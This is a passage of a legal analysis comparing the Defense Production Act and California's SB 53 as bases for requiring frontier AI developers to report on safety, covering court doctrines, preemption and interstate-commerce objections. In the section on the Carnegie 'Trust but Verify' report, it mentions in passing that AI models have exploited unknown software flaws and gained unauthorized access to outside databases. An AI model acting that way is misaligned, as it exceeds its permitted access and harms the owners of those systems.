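The industry-study sentence does not justify everything in section 4.2, however. It covers the industry's capabilities "to support the national defense", which fits the reports on clusters, training and security much better than the results of weapons tests. To collect those results, the Commerce Department would have needed the broader first sentence of section 705, to which Mehra's limit fully applies.

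Mehra also concedes that courts would probably defer to Trump if he required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She lists among the Act's lawful uses a requirement that developers evaluate and train their models to counter attacks on defense networks, which would demand more of a company than section 4.2 did. If the Act permits that, the subject of Biden's reports cannot have made them unlawful, and her remaining complaint is about his reasons for wanting them.

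### Whether the reports had enough to do with defense

Mehra judges those reasons by asking whether there is a "nexus", a real connection between what a president orders and the statute's purpose. She takes the test from *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich*, a 1996 decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

The case concerned the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets a president set the policies he considers necessary for economical and efficient federal purchasing. In March 1995 President Bill Clinton used it to bar agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced lawfully striking workers. The Department of Justice's *Authority to Issue Executive Order on Government Procurement* (1995) records that government lawyers had approved the order. Federal contractors and subcontractors employed about 26 million people, or 22 percent of the labor force,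 so the order in effect set labor policy for much of the economy. The court struck it down.

Mehra reads *Reich* as requiring a direct connection between an order and the core purposes of the statute behind it. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* gives that reading less support. By its account, the court ruled against Clinton because his order conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, which preserves an employer's right to hire permanent replacements. The court did not suggest that he had exceeded the Procurement Act, and it reaffirmed that a president has broad authority under that Act where a nexus exists.

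The test dates from 1979, and presidents have usually passed it. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* the D.C. Circuit let President Jimmy Carter deny contracts above $5 million to companies that did not follow his voluntary wage and price standards, even though this might temporarily raise the price of some contracts. In 2003 the same court upheld an order requiring contractors to post notices about union dues, though it conceded that the link to efficient purchasing "may seem attenuated". In 2009 a federal district court in Maryland held that a president's explanation need only be reasonable and rational, and does not have to be supported by evidence in a record.

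*Liberty Mutual Insurance Co. v. Friedman*, which the Fourth Circuit decided in 1981, is a better case for objectors. The Labor Department had tried to impose recordkeeping and affirmative action duties on an insurer that covered federal contractors' workers but had no federal contract of its own. The court found the connection to procurement too weak. An AI developer that sells only to the public could argue that its connection to defense is also too weak. It could add that courts were lenient in the procurement cases partly because a company may decline the government's business, whereas no one may refuse a demand under section 705.

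A court would have much less to infer under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act than under the Procurement Act. Section 705 names reports and covers "any person", while the Procurement Act refers to economy and efficiency and leaves courts to work out what follows.

The remaining question is what the reports were for. Mehra quotes passages in which Biden wanted AI to be "ethically developed", called for labels on AI-generated content, and warned of discrimination, disinformation and harm to workers. If he had wanted the reports for those reasons, they would have failed any serious nexus test, since bias in hiring software has almost nothing to do with the industrial base. But the passages come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, which introduced more than 100 pages of instructions to many agencies on many subjects, and none of the reports required by section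 4.2 concerned bias or jobs.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model is also tied to defense. It lists risks to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety", nearly the same phrases Congress used in the Act to define critical infrastructure, and the Act counts protecting that infrastructure as national defense.

A court following *Kahn* would probably have accepted the defense purpose of section 4.2, taken by itself. Critics can still object that this purpose has no clear limit. If the harm that strangers might do with a product makes it a matter of national defense, a president could demand quarterly reports from the makers of fertilizer, drones or laboratory equipment. The judges in *Reich* had a similar worry, noting that a later president with the power Clinton claimed could have required contractors to replace their strikers. Defenders can answer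 that a president who obtains information under section 705 gains no power to act on it. This makes the broad reading less dangerous but does not limit it.

### The major questions doctrine and the tariff ruling

A plausible reading of section 705 might not have been enough to uphold the reporting duty if a court had applied the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, the executive must point to clear authorization from Congress when it claims a power of vast economic or political significance. Judges also consider the history and breadth of the claimed power. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it refused to read the Environmental Protection Agency's power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants as a power to move the country off coal.

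Mehra thought a court might apply the doctrine to section 4.2. She had no cost figures, but she expected companies to spend heavily on compliance and to fall behind competitors if the work delayed their products. As a sign of political importance, she pointed to the 694 AI bills introduced in 45 states in 2024, of which 80 became law. She acknowledged that courts had traditionally used the doctrine against agency regulations, and said only that extending it to executive orders was "not inconceivable". Some appeals courts had already used it against Biden's order requiring federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated. *A Missed Opportunity*, a note in the *Cardozo Law Review*, criticizes them for applying the doctrine to a power that Congress had given to the president himself.

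A year after Mehra's brief, the Supreme Court ruled on tariffs that Trump had imposed after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" the importation of foreign property in a declared emergency. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that the statute did not authorize tariffs.

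The six justices in the majority agreed about the statute's wording but, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) stresses, split sharply over the major questions doctrine. All six joined the part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion that distinguished a power to regulate from a power to tax. Roberts wrote that when Congress grants the power to impose tariffs, it does so expressly and with careful limits. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him in also applying the doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

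Roberts's discussion of emergency statutes matters most for the Defense Production Act. The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to such statutes because Congress makes them broad on purpose. Roberts rejected this, as a majority had done in 2023 when the Court stopped Biden from canceling $430 billion in student debt. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's warning in the steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also counted it against the government that no president had used the 1977 law for tariffs in half a century. A critic of section 4.2 could similarly argue that presidents had held powers under the Act for 73 years before one used it to continuously monitor a commercial technology.

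The wording of the two statutes differs in ways that help Biden's defenders. The 1977 law never mentions tariffs, but section 705 does mention reports. In the part of the opinion that had six votes, Roberts also contrasted the 1977 law with a trade statute that lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary", which he called "sweeping, discretion-conferring language" that the 1977 law lacks. Section 705 is similarly broad, letting the president require what is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion".

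Section 705 also does not depend on a declared emergency. Congress wrote into the Act that it serves defense requirements "during peacetime" as well as in emergencies. Some early critics had objected that AI was not a national emergency. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, made a related argument in its comment on the proposed rule, according to Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. It called the Act an emergency statute that the government should not use in ordinary times for purposes only loosely tied to defense production.

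It is also doubtful that a reporting duty on at most 15 companies was "major". By the government's account, the tariffs would have cut the federal deficit by $4 trillion. Roberts's other examples included the student debt case and a 2021 ruling against a pandemic ban on evictions, where nearly $50 billion was at stake. The Commerce Department expected its AI rule to take 5,000 hours a year. Even at $1,000 an hour, that would cost $5 million, about one ten-thousandth of the amount in the evictions case.

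Critics have a better argument about political significance, because the reports would have begun federal oversight of an industry that Congress had not chosen to regulate. Bullock, who defended the proposed rule, thought it might be the most significant federal AI regulation yet. But the cases Roberts discussed at greatest length were about power to change what people did or owed, by canceling loans, requiring vaccinations or forcing a move away from coal. The Commerce Department's rule would only have required companies to answer questions. The major questions doctrine is a greater threat to the Pentagon's claims under Title I. Rozenshtein argues that it weighs against using the Act to make a company supply a product it does not already make.

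The split among the justices also gives the order's defenders some support. Only three justices applied the major questions doctrine to the tariffs. Gorsuch complained that Kagan and Sotomayor had read broad grants of power generously in earlier dissents, which suggests that they might have read section 705 the same way. The three dissenters, Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, are harder to predict. They would not have applied the doctrine to a statute about foreign affairs, but they had joined major questions rulings before, and they might not have seen a duty to report on domestic training runs as a matter of foreign affairs.

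### Deference to the president

Mehra cites *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, for the point that courts need not accept a president's view of his own powers. Lawyers mostly cite the case for Jackson's concurring opinion, which says a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against its will. When Congress has been silent, he is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight".

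Truman lost *Youngstown* partly because Congress had considered and rejected seizure to settle labor disputes. Congress had not rejected AI reporting in the same way. Mehra counts more than 120 AI bills before Congress, only a handful of which became law, but a stalled bill is weaker evidence of opposition than a rejected proposal. *Youngstown* therefore adds little to the argument over section 705. Biden had congressional authorization if the section covers the reports, and would have struggled to find another source of power to demand them from private companies if it does not.

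The end of *Chevron* deference mattered more in practice. Since the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts had accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court abandoned that approach in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, less than three months before the Commerce Department proposed its AI rule. A judge would have had to decide independently what "administration" means in section 705.

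Losing this deference hurt the government less than it might seem. In *Reich*, its lawyers had not defended similar deference to a president's reading on appeal. *Loper Bright* also still allowed Congress to give officials discretion by statute, for example through a word such as "appropriate", which it used in section 705. Judges would still have decided the limits of that discretion.

### A standing duty in place of a single study

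Even lawyers who thought section 4.2 was lawful found its form unusual. The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 for one-time assessments, including one of the AI industry in 1994. The quarterly reports would have had no end date, because officials wanted current information whenever they made policy decisions.

The Institute for Law & AI memo dismisses other objections to the order as "legally dubious" but is less certain about this one. It calls the peacetime use of section 705 and the indefinite duration historically unusual, and finds "potentially troubling issues" of executive overreach.

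Critics can also cite President George H.W. Bush, who remarked when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992 that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" on the people who own and work in American businesses. The remark has no legal force, and Congress expressly added industry studies to the section 11 years later.

The text partly supports each side. The word "studies" suggests an inquiry with a subject and an end. The rule that a competent authority must first define an inquiry's scope is also hard to follow when officials have not yet decided what they will ask in later quarters. But the first sentence of section 705 lets the president require people to keep records, a duty that normally continues over time. Bullock points out that nothing in the Act forbids a continuous survey. The department could also have addressed the scope problem by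 settling each quarter's questions in advance.

In 2021, James Baker, the former judge whose work on Title I Rozenshtein uses, wrote *A DPA for the 21st Century* for CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The study treats the Act as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI. In passages that Bullock quotes, Baker calls the authority in section 705 clear and strong, and predicts that using it on AI companies would meet with "challenge and controversy".

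He was right about the controversy, although little of it came from the companies that would have had to report. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting as such. In its comment on the proposed rule, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted the department to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure and verify the "continuous availability" of safe and reliable AI. A limit like that might have strengthened the rule in court, because the Act's purpose, according to Mehra, is to ensure availability.

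Other objections concerned the policy, not its legality. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, Hodan Omaar argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that computing thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. Grabow's Cato essay, published nearly two years after Trump revoked the order, mainly criticizes presidents' use of the Act to subsidize favored industries, which section 4.2 did not do.

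### Why no court decided

No court ruled on whether the Act authorized section 4.2. Bullock thought that probably only a company subject to the reporting duty could have sued. The leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, and none of them sued. In October 2024 Bullock expected the requirements to last unless the next administration abandoned them, and three months later Trump revoked the order. The Act's reach over AI was still unsettled in May 2026, when Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, wrote that it was hard to assess whether a president could make developers submit their models for vetting. Lawfare listed the Act among a few possible authorities.

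Settling the matter would have taken a ruling from the Supreme Court, or at least the D.C. Circuit, in a developer's challenge to a final rule. A court could have upheld the survey that the Commerce Department sent out in January 2024 as an ordinary industry study, without considering a permanent reporting duty. In a challenge to a final rule, the judges would have had to decide whether "administration" of the Act includes collecting information about a product's dangers before the government has decided to use any of its other powers, and whether officials may go on collecting it indefinitely. If they had answered yes to both, all of section 4.2 would have stood. If they had relied only on the industry-study sentence, they might have upheld the reports on clusters, training and security but not those on biological-weapons tests.

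## The case that a state statute is the firmer basis

A state legislature can require the results of biological-weapons tests because they concern public safety, without having to connect them to the supply of things needed for national defense.

The main argument for using state law is that legislators write the reporting duty themselves, so no official has to rely on a power that an older statute might not grant. This avoids several objections to the 2023 order. Critics asked whether Congress had delegated the power, whether the reports served the Act's purpose, and whether the Act was clear enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine.

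### Police power

*Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) is a classic statement of the police power. Massachusetts let local boards of health require vaccination, and Cambridge did so during a smallpox outbreak. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him five dollars. The Supreme Court upheld the law, holding that the police power covers at least reasonable regulations to protect public health and safety. Judges could still strike down a measure that was arbitrary or had no real relation to those ends.

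In a 2012 case on health insurance, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not use its power over interstate commerce to make people buy insurance, although it upheld the penalty for being uninsured as a tax. Massachusetts had already imposed a similar requirement on its own residents. Chief Justice John Roberts explained that the limit does not apply to the states "because the Constitution is not the source of their power".

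SB 53 is a mild measure by the standard in *Jacobson*. Massachusetts could penalize a man for refusing vaccination, while California requires a few companies to write, publish and file documents about dangers that many of them acknowledge. But the police power only gives a state authority to legislate on a subject. A law within that power can still violate the Constitution, and judges now apply stricter tests than *Jacobson*'s to laws that restrict or compel speech.

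### The presumption against preemption

The police power would be worth much less if courts readily interpreted federal statutes as displacing state law. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court said it would assume that Congress had not displaced the states' historic police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". The Court found such a purpose in that case because Congress had made the Secretary of Agriculture's authority over federally licensed warehouses exclusive, and it set aside much of Illinois's regulation of grain warehouses.

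In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug had won damages under Vermont law because the label's warning was inadequate. The manufacturer argued that federal approval of the label preempted the state claim. The Supreme Court disagreed, noting that Congress had expressly preempted such claims for medical devices but never for prescription drugs. It also refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's statement that state lawsuits interfered with its work.

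These cases favor California, because by December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI reporting that could displace SB 53. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, presented SB 53 as building on that vote in a press release days later, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Courts give little weight to failed proposals when they interpret an existing law, and a later Congress could still pass a ban. But the vote makes it hard to argue that Congress has already displaced state AI laws by implication.

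The presumption against preemption has limits. In 2000 the Supreme Court declined to apply it to Washington State's rules for oil tankers, because the federal government had long regulated shipping. In 2016 the Court held that the presumption does not apply when a federal statute expressly states what it preempts. California is therefore in a stronger position when it describes SB 53 as a public safety law than as a national security law.

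### SB 1047 in committee

Legislative staff seem to have taken this authority for granted. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a 38-page analysis for a hearing on April 2, examines the bill's definitions, workability, enforcement and effect on competition, but not whether the Constitution allowed California to pass it. The closest it comes to a legal objection is a warning that the bill relied so often on what was "reasonable" that it might be hard to interpret. It treats Biden's order as support for the bill, noting how closely the two matched.

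The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), written for a June hearing, relied on the Senate's general analysis and concentrated on amendments. It left changes to the enforcement provisions for Wiener to work out with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. These two analyses do not discuss the state's power, as one would expect if that power was too settled to need defending. They would therefore give California's lawyers little help in answering a constitutional challenge.

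Opponents mostly argued about who should regulate AI, not who had the legal authority to do so. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the federal government was already addressing AI safety appropriately. In a letter to the Senate committee, it and other trade associations stressed national consistency and cited the reports required by Biden's order as evidence that federal officials were acting. Trump revoked the order less than four months after the veto, ending the federal reports the associations had relied on.

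Some opponents did object on constitutional grounds. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, called the bill "questionably constitutional", arguing that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. That objection concerns the limits on a state's power and would apply to a federal law as well.

Wiener's own argument for state action was political. He told the Senate committee that California had "an indispensable role to play" because joint action by the White House and Congress was in doubt. His argument explains why the state wanted to act, but the state's legal power did not depend on Congress's failure to act.

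### The veto message

Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 objected to the bill's design and expressed no doubt about the state's authority. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, quotes the message at length. Newsom wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

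Newsom sided with Wiener on the state's power, rejecting the view that California had no role in regulating AI's possible effects on national security. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did not act, as long as it rested on evidence and science. Biden's order was in force at the time, so Newsom evidently did not think it made state legislation unnecessary.

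SB 53 did not fully meet his objections. It still decides coverage by computing power and places most of its duties on the largest companies. CalChamber and two other trade associations complained in 2025 that this would miss small developers of powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. The legislature conceded in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The biggest change since the veto was that the state no longer proposed to bar a model's release.

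### "Trust but verify"

The new approach came from the working group that Newsom set up after the veto. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, published on June 17, 2025, recommended a principle it called "trust but verify", under which companies use their own expertise to manage the risks of their models but disclose enough for outsiders to check what they say. The report did not endorse any bill. The group compared AI with the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

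That July, Wiener rewrote SB 53 around this principle. He said its requirements codified voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had already made. This makes the law easier to defend legally as reasonable, because it mostly requires companies to keep their own promises. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would formalize what the company and many of its competitors were already doing. The company preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

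SB 53 is weaker on verification. An earlier version would have required independent audits starting in 2030. The Assembly committee's analysts thought this requirement matched the working group's emphasis on outside evaluation. Legislators removed it in September 2025, so the public mostly has to rely on companies' own accounts of their compliance.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November 2026 Carnegie report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, gives the fullest defense of the approach. It argues that SB 53 eases a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act too soon but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 produces evidence that can guide later laws, including federal ones. The report notes that AI models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, which had been only hypothetical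 risks. It also credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. Newsom had described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

Several of the report's writers have ties to the law or to the companies it covers. Cuéllar, who co-led the working group, now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen, another co-author, works at the California office that receives companies' reports. Even so, Ziosi and colleagues do not present SB 53 as sufficient. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their summary defends the law as a source of evidence and does not discuss its constitutional basis.

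### What SB 53 spells out

When the Commerce Department proposed its AI rule in 2024, it had to explain why the Defense Production Act, a law about defense supply, covered safety tests. The California legislature, by contrast, stated SB 53's purpose in the statute itself, in 16 findings reproduced in the AGORA database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The legislature found that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, despite their voluntary commitments, and that public authorities needed prompt reports of incidents to respond to emerging dangers.

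A judge therefore does not have to look for the law's purpose in a president's general remarks about AI, as Mehra did with the 2023 order. The findings do not settle a constitutional challenge, and a court applying a strict test would want evidence for them. But they are probably enough if the state has to show only a reasonable connection between the reports and public safety.

SB 53 also specifies details that Biden left to officials. It defines 12 terms, including "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "deploy". An incident report has to state only a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The Commerce Department, by contrast, could have asked about any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. Some of SB 53's wording is still loose, and the trade associations objected that companies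 could disagree about what counted as a "specific and substantial danger" under its whistleblower rules.

Legislators also left state agencies little room to expand the law. The July version let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but the final version reserves such changes to the legislature. This protects the law from a state version of the argument that officials have exceeded their authority, but it also means California cannot quickly correct a threshold that stops working. New York avoided this problem by letting its regulator write rules, though a company could challenge those rules as going beyond the statute.

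SB 53 names who receives the reports and who enforces the law. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that legislators changed the bill to send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general. The office must restrict summaries of internal risk to staff who need them. It may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security. Only the attorney general may sue for civil penalties. Legislators also made the findings that the state constitution requires before a law can withhold government records from the public, so the reports' confidentiality would be hard to challenge on that ground.

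A statute can name an enforcer without giving it enough money. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Justice expected its work under the bill to cost about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The department said it could not absorb these costs and would need an additional appropriation.

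Elected legislators also had to vote on the duties. The Senate's 37–0 vote in May 2025 is weak evidence of support for the reporting rules, because Wiener had not yet added them. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Senate approved the final text 29–8 on September 13. The Assembly had passed it the day before. The Senate's analysts gave the Assembly vote as 45–7 before the roll call was available, while the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 votes in favor. Congress has often renewed the Defense Production Act but has never voted on whether AI developers should report under it.

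Most of these advantages come from passing a statute for the purpose, which Congress could also do. It could define the same terms, make similar findings and rely on its power over interstate commerce, with little of the preemption risk that a state faces. The case for state law is therefore much stronger when the alternative is a president using an old statute than when it is a new act of Congress.

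### The clauses that yield to federal law

California's SB 53 reduces the risk of conflict with federal law in several ways. It does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Companies may redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, but they must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

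The preemption clause adds little by itself, because valid federal law would prevail anyway. It does direct that only the conflicting part be set aside, and a separate severability clause protects the rest of the law if one provision is struck down. The contract clause may matter more. If the Pentagon hired a company to build a model and barred it from disclosing the work, the company could follow the contract without violating SB 53, as long as the two strictly conflicted. A dispute with a federal agency would then be less likely to become a challenge to the validity of the whole law.

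The most detailed provision lets the state accept federal incident reporting in place of its own:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its standards for incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.
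2. A developer that wants to use the federal route declares this to the office.
3. The developer then complies with California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates California law.
4. If the federal standard no longer qualifies, the office must withdraw the designation.

Because guidance documents can qualify, a company could choose to follow voluntary federal guidance and then face a California penalty for failing to do so. This option covers only incident reporting, so companies would still have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports and send summaries of internal risk to the state. Section 4.2 of the 2023 order could not have qualified even if it had remained in force, because it did not require companies to report incidents.

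The legislative record contains little about why the drafters included these provisions. The Assembly committee's analysts suggested that the designation process might lay the groundwork for a national standard on incident reporting, but they did not describe it as protection against a lawsuit. Still, it is fairly clear that the provisions make preemption less likely. Courts can find preemption when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when a state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. SB 53 lets a company satisfy both governments with one set of incident reports. The Department of Technology must also recommend definitions that match federal ones where this is consistent with the law's purposes. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on the same risks.

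These clauses apply only when there is a federal law or contract to yield to. They do not help against a claim that California is regulating too much business outside its borders, because a company can make that claim under the Constitution even when Congress has not acted.

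## The case that state law is the more exposed basis

SB 53's drafters could write the law to yield to federal statutes and contracts, but they could not exempt it from the Constitution's limits on state power. Critics rely on those limits when they argue that California is regulating a national industry. They add that the Trump administration has set out to displace such laws, and that catastrophic AI risk is a national security matter for the federal government.

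### One state and a national market

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not interfere too much with interstate trade even when Congress has done nothing, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. It is the obvious objection to a law like SB 53, because a handful of companies build frontier models and sell them everywhere. Trump raised it in the executive order he signed on December 11, 2025, complaining that some state AI laws reach beyond the state's borders, according to *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block.

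A court first checks whether a state law discriminates by treating out-of-state businesses worse than local ones. Laws that do so almost always fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's ban on waste from other states because the state still buried its own waste in the same landfills.

A law that treats everyone alike faces an easier test. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), it stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In that case, Arizona had ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack its melons in the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The Court ruled for the grower, which already packed them just over the border in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new plant.

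Challengers also relied on a rule against state laws that control business outside the state. They drew it largely from *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), in which the Court struck down a state law requiring brewers to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states. Read broadly, the rule would threaten most state regulation of companies that operate nationally.

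The Court rejected that broad reading in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so the cost fell mostly on farmers in other states. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state producers, but argued that it was invalid because it changed how farmers in Iowa and North Carolina raised pigs. All nine justices refused to adopt a near-automatic rule against such effects. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained the older cases as rulings against protectionism, and pointed out that many state laws affect behavior elsewhere in a national market.

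The justices agreed much less about *Pike*. Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh animal welfare against producers' costs, while the other six kept the test. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden. The producers still lost because one of the five, Barrett, voted to dismiss the case on the ground that courts could not do the weighing. A company with good evidence of heavy costs therefore still has an argument under *Pike*.

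### A developer based in Texas

A developer that has its headquarters in Texas and its data centers in Tennessee, and sells access to its model across the country, could not show that SB 53 discriminates against out-of-state companies. The law applies the same duties to every developer above its thresholds, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California.

The developer would also have difficulty winning under the *Pike* test. SB 53 requires it to write, publish and file documents, many of which the leading companies already produce voluntarily, and the state can claim to be reducing the risk of mass casualties. The Supreme Court said in a 1978 case about gasoline retailers that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not particular companies.

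Industry groups can cite a November 2025 estimate from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expected from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, but a court would want to know what SB 53 costs.

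The trade group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a Washington panel in December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He warned that states could define AI products differently and impose conflicting duties, which smaller businesses would struggle to meet. Such conflicts can make an even-handed law unconstitutional. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule that required curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and no truck could lawfully use the same set in both states.

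The frontier laws do not yet conflict in this way. New York and Illinois largely copied California's definitions, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident will normally meet California's 15-day deadline too. The argument will get stronger if later states write incompatible definitions or require different formats for the same report.

The Texas developer's best claim is that California is regulating beyond its borders. *Ross* did not settle whether a state may directly regulate a transaction that takes place wholly outside it. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, barred the state from imposing an artists' royalty on art sales made entirely elsewhere. In 2025, after *Ross*, the Eighth Circuit blocked a Minnesota law on generic drug prices for a similar reason.

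California's SB 53 is somewhat exposed because its definition of a frontier developer does not mention California, whereas New York limited its law to models with some connection to the state. Read literally, SB 53 would require a company that had never done business in California to send the state summaries of the risks from models that only its own engineers in Texas use.

A court could avoid that result without striking down the law. California courts presume that the legislature does not intend its statutes to apply to conduct outside the state, and SB 53's severability clause lets a judge remove one duty and keep the rest. Few companies would benefit from such a ruling, because a developer that sells to Californians has a connection to the state that would support requiring at least the transparency reports on its released models.

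### What an executive order can displace

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause, which places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. The clause does not list executive orders, so a president needs the same kind of legal authority to override a state law as to impose duties on a company.

The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of several Mexican nationals, and President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Court held that the memorandum did not bind the state. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court added that the "priorities or preferences of federal officers" do not override state law under the Supremacy Clause.

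Congress can pass a statute that overrides state law when it wants one national rule. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives two examples: airline prices and routes, which a 1978 statute removed from state control, and emissions from new cars, which states may regulate only in limited circumstances. Congress has passed no such statute for AI, so Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 did not suspend any state law. Trump instead told federal agencies to act against state AI laws in three ways.

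**Lawsuits.** The order directed Attorney General Pam Bondi to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and she did so in a memorandum on January 9, 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force's lawyers were to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override them, or that they are otherwise illegal. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" laws and refer some of them to the task force.

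**Money.** The order told the Commerce Department to limit the grants that states with onerous AI laws could receive from a $42.5 billion program to extend high-speed internet. The restriction applies to funds for purposes other than building networks. The order also told other agencies to consider whether they could make grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws. These conditions put pressure on a state but leave its law in force. They may also be invalid. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that Trump could not withhold federal grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorized the condition.

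Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Such a standard would threaten SB 53 more directly than anything else in the order, because a valid federal regulation can preempt state law. But no statute expressly gives the commission power over AI developers, and the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an agency cannot preempt state law without authority from Congress. The administration would be reading a power to demand AI reports into an old statute about something else, as critics had accused Biden of doing, although the provision Biden relied on does mention reports.

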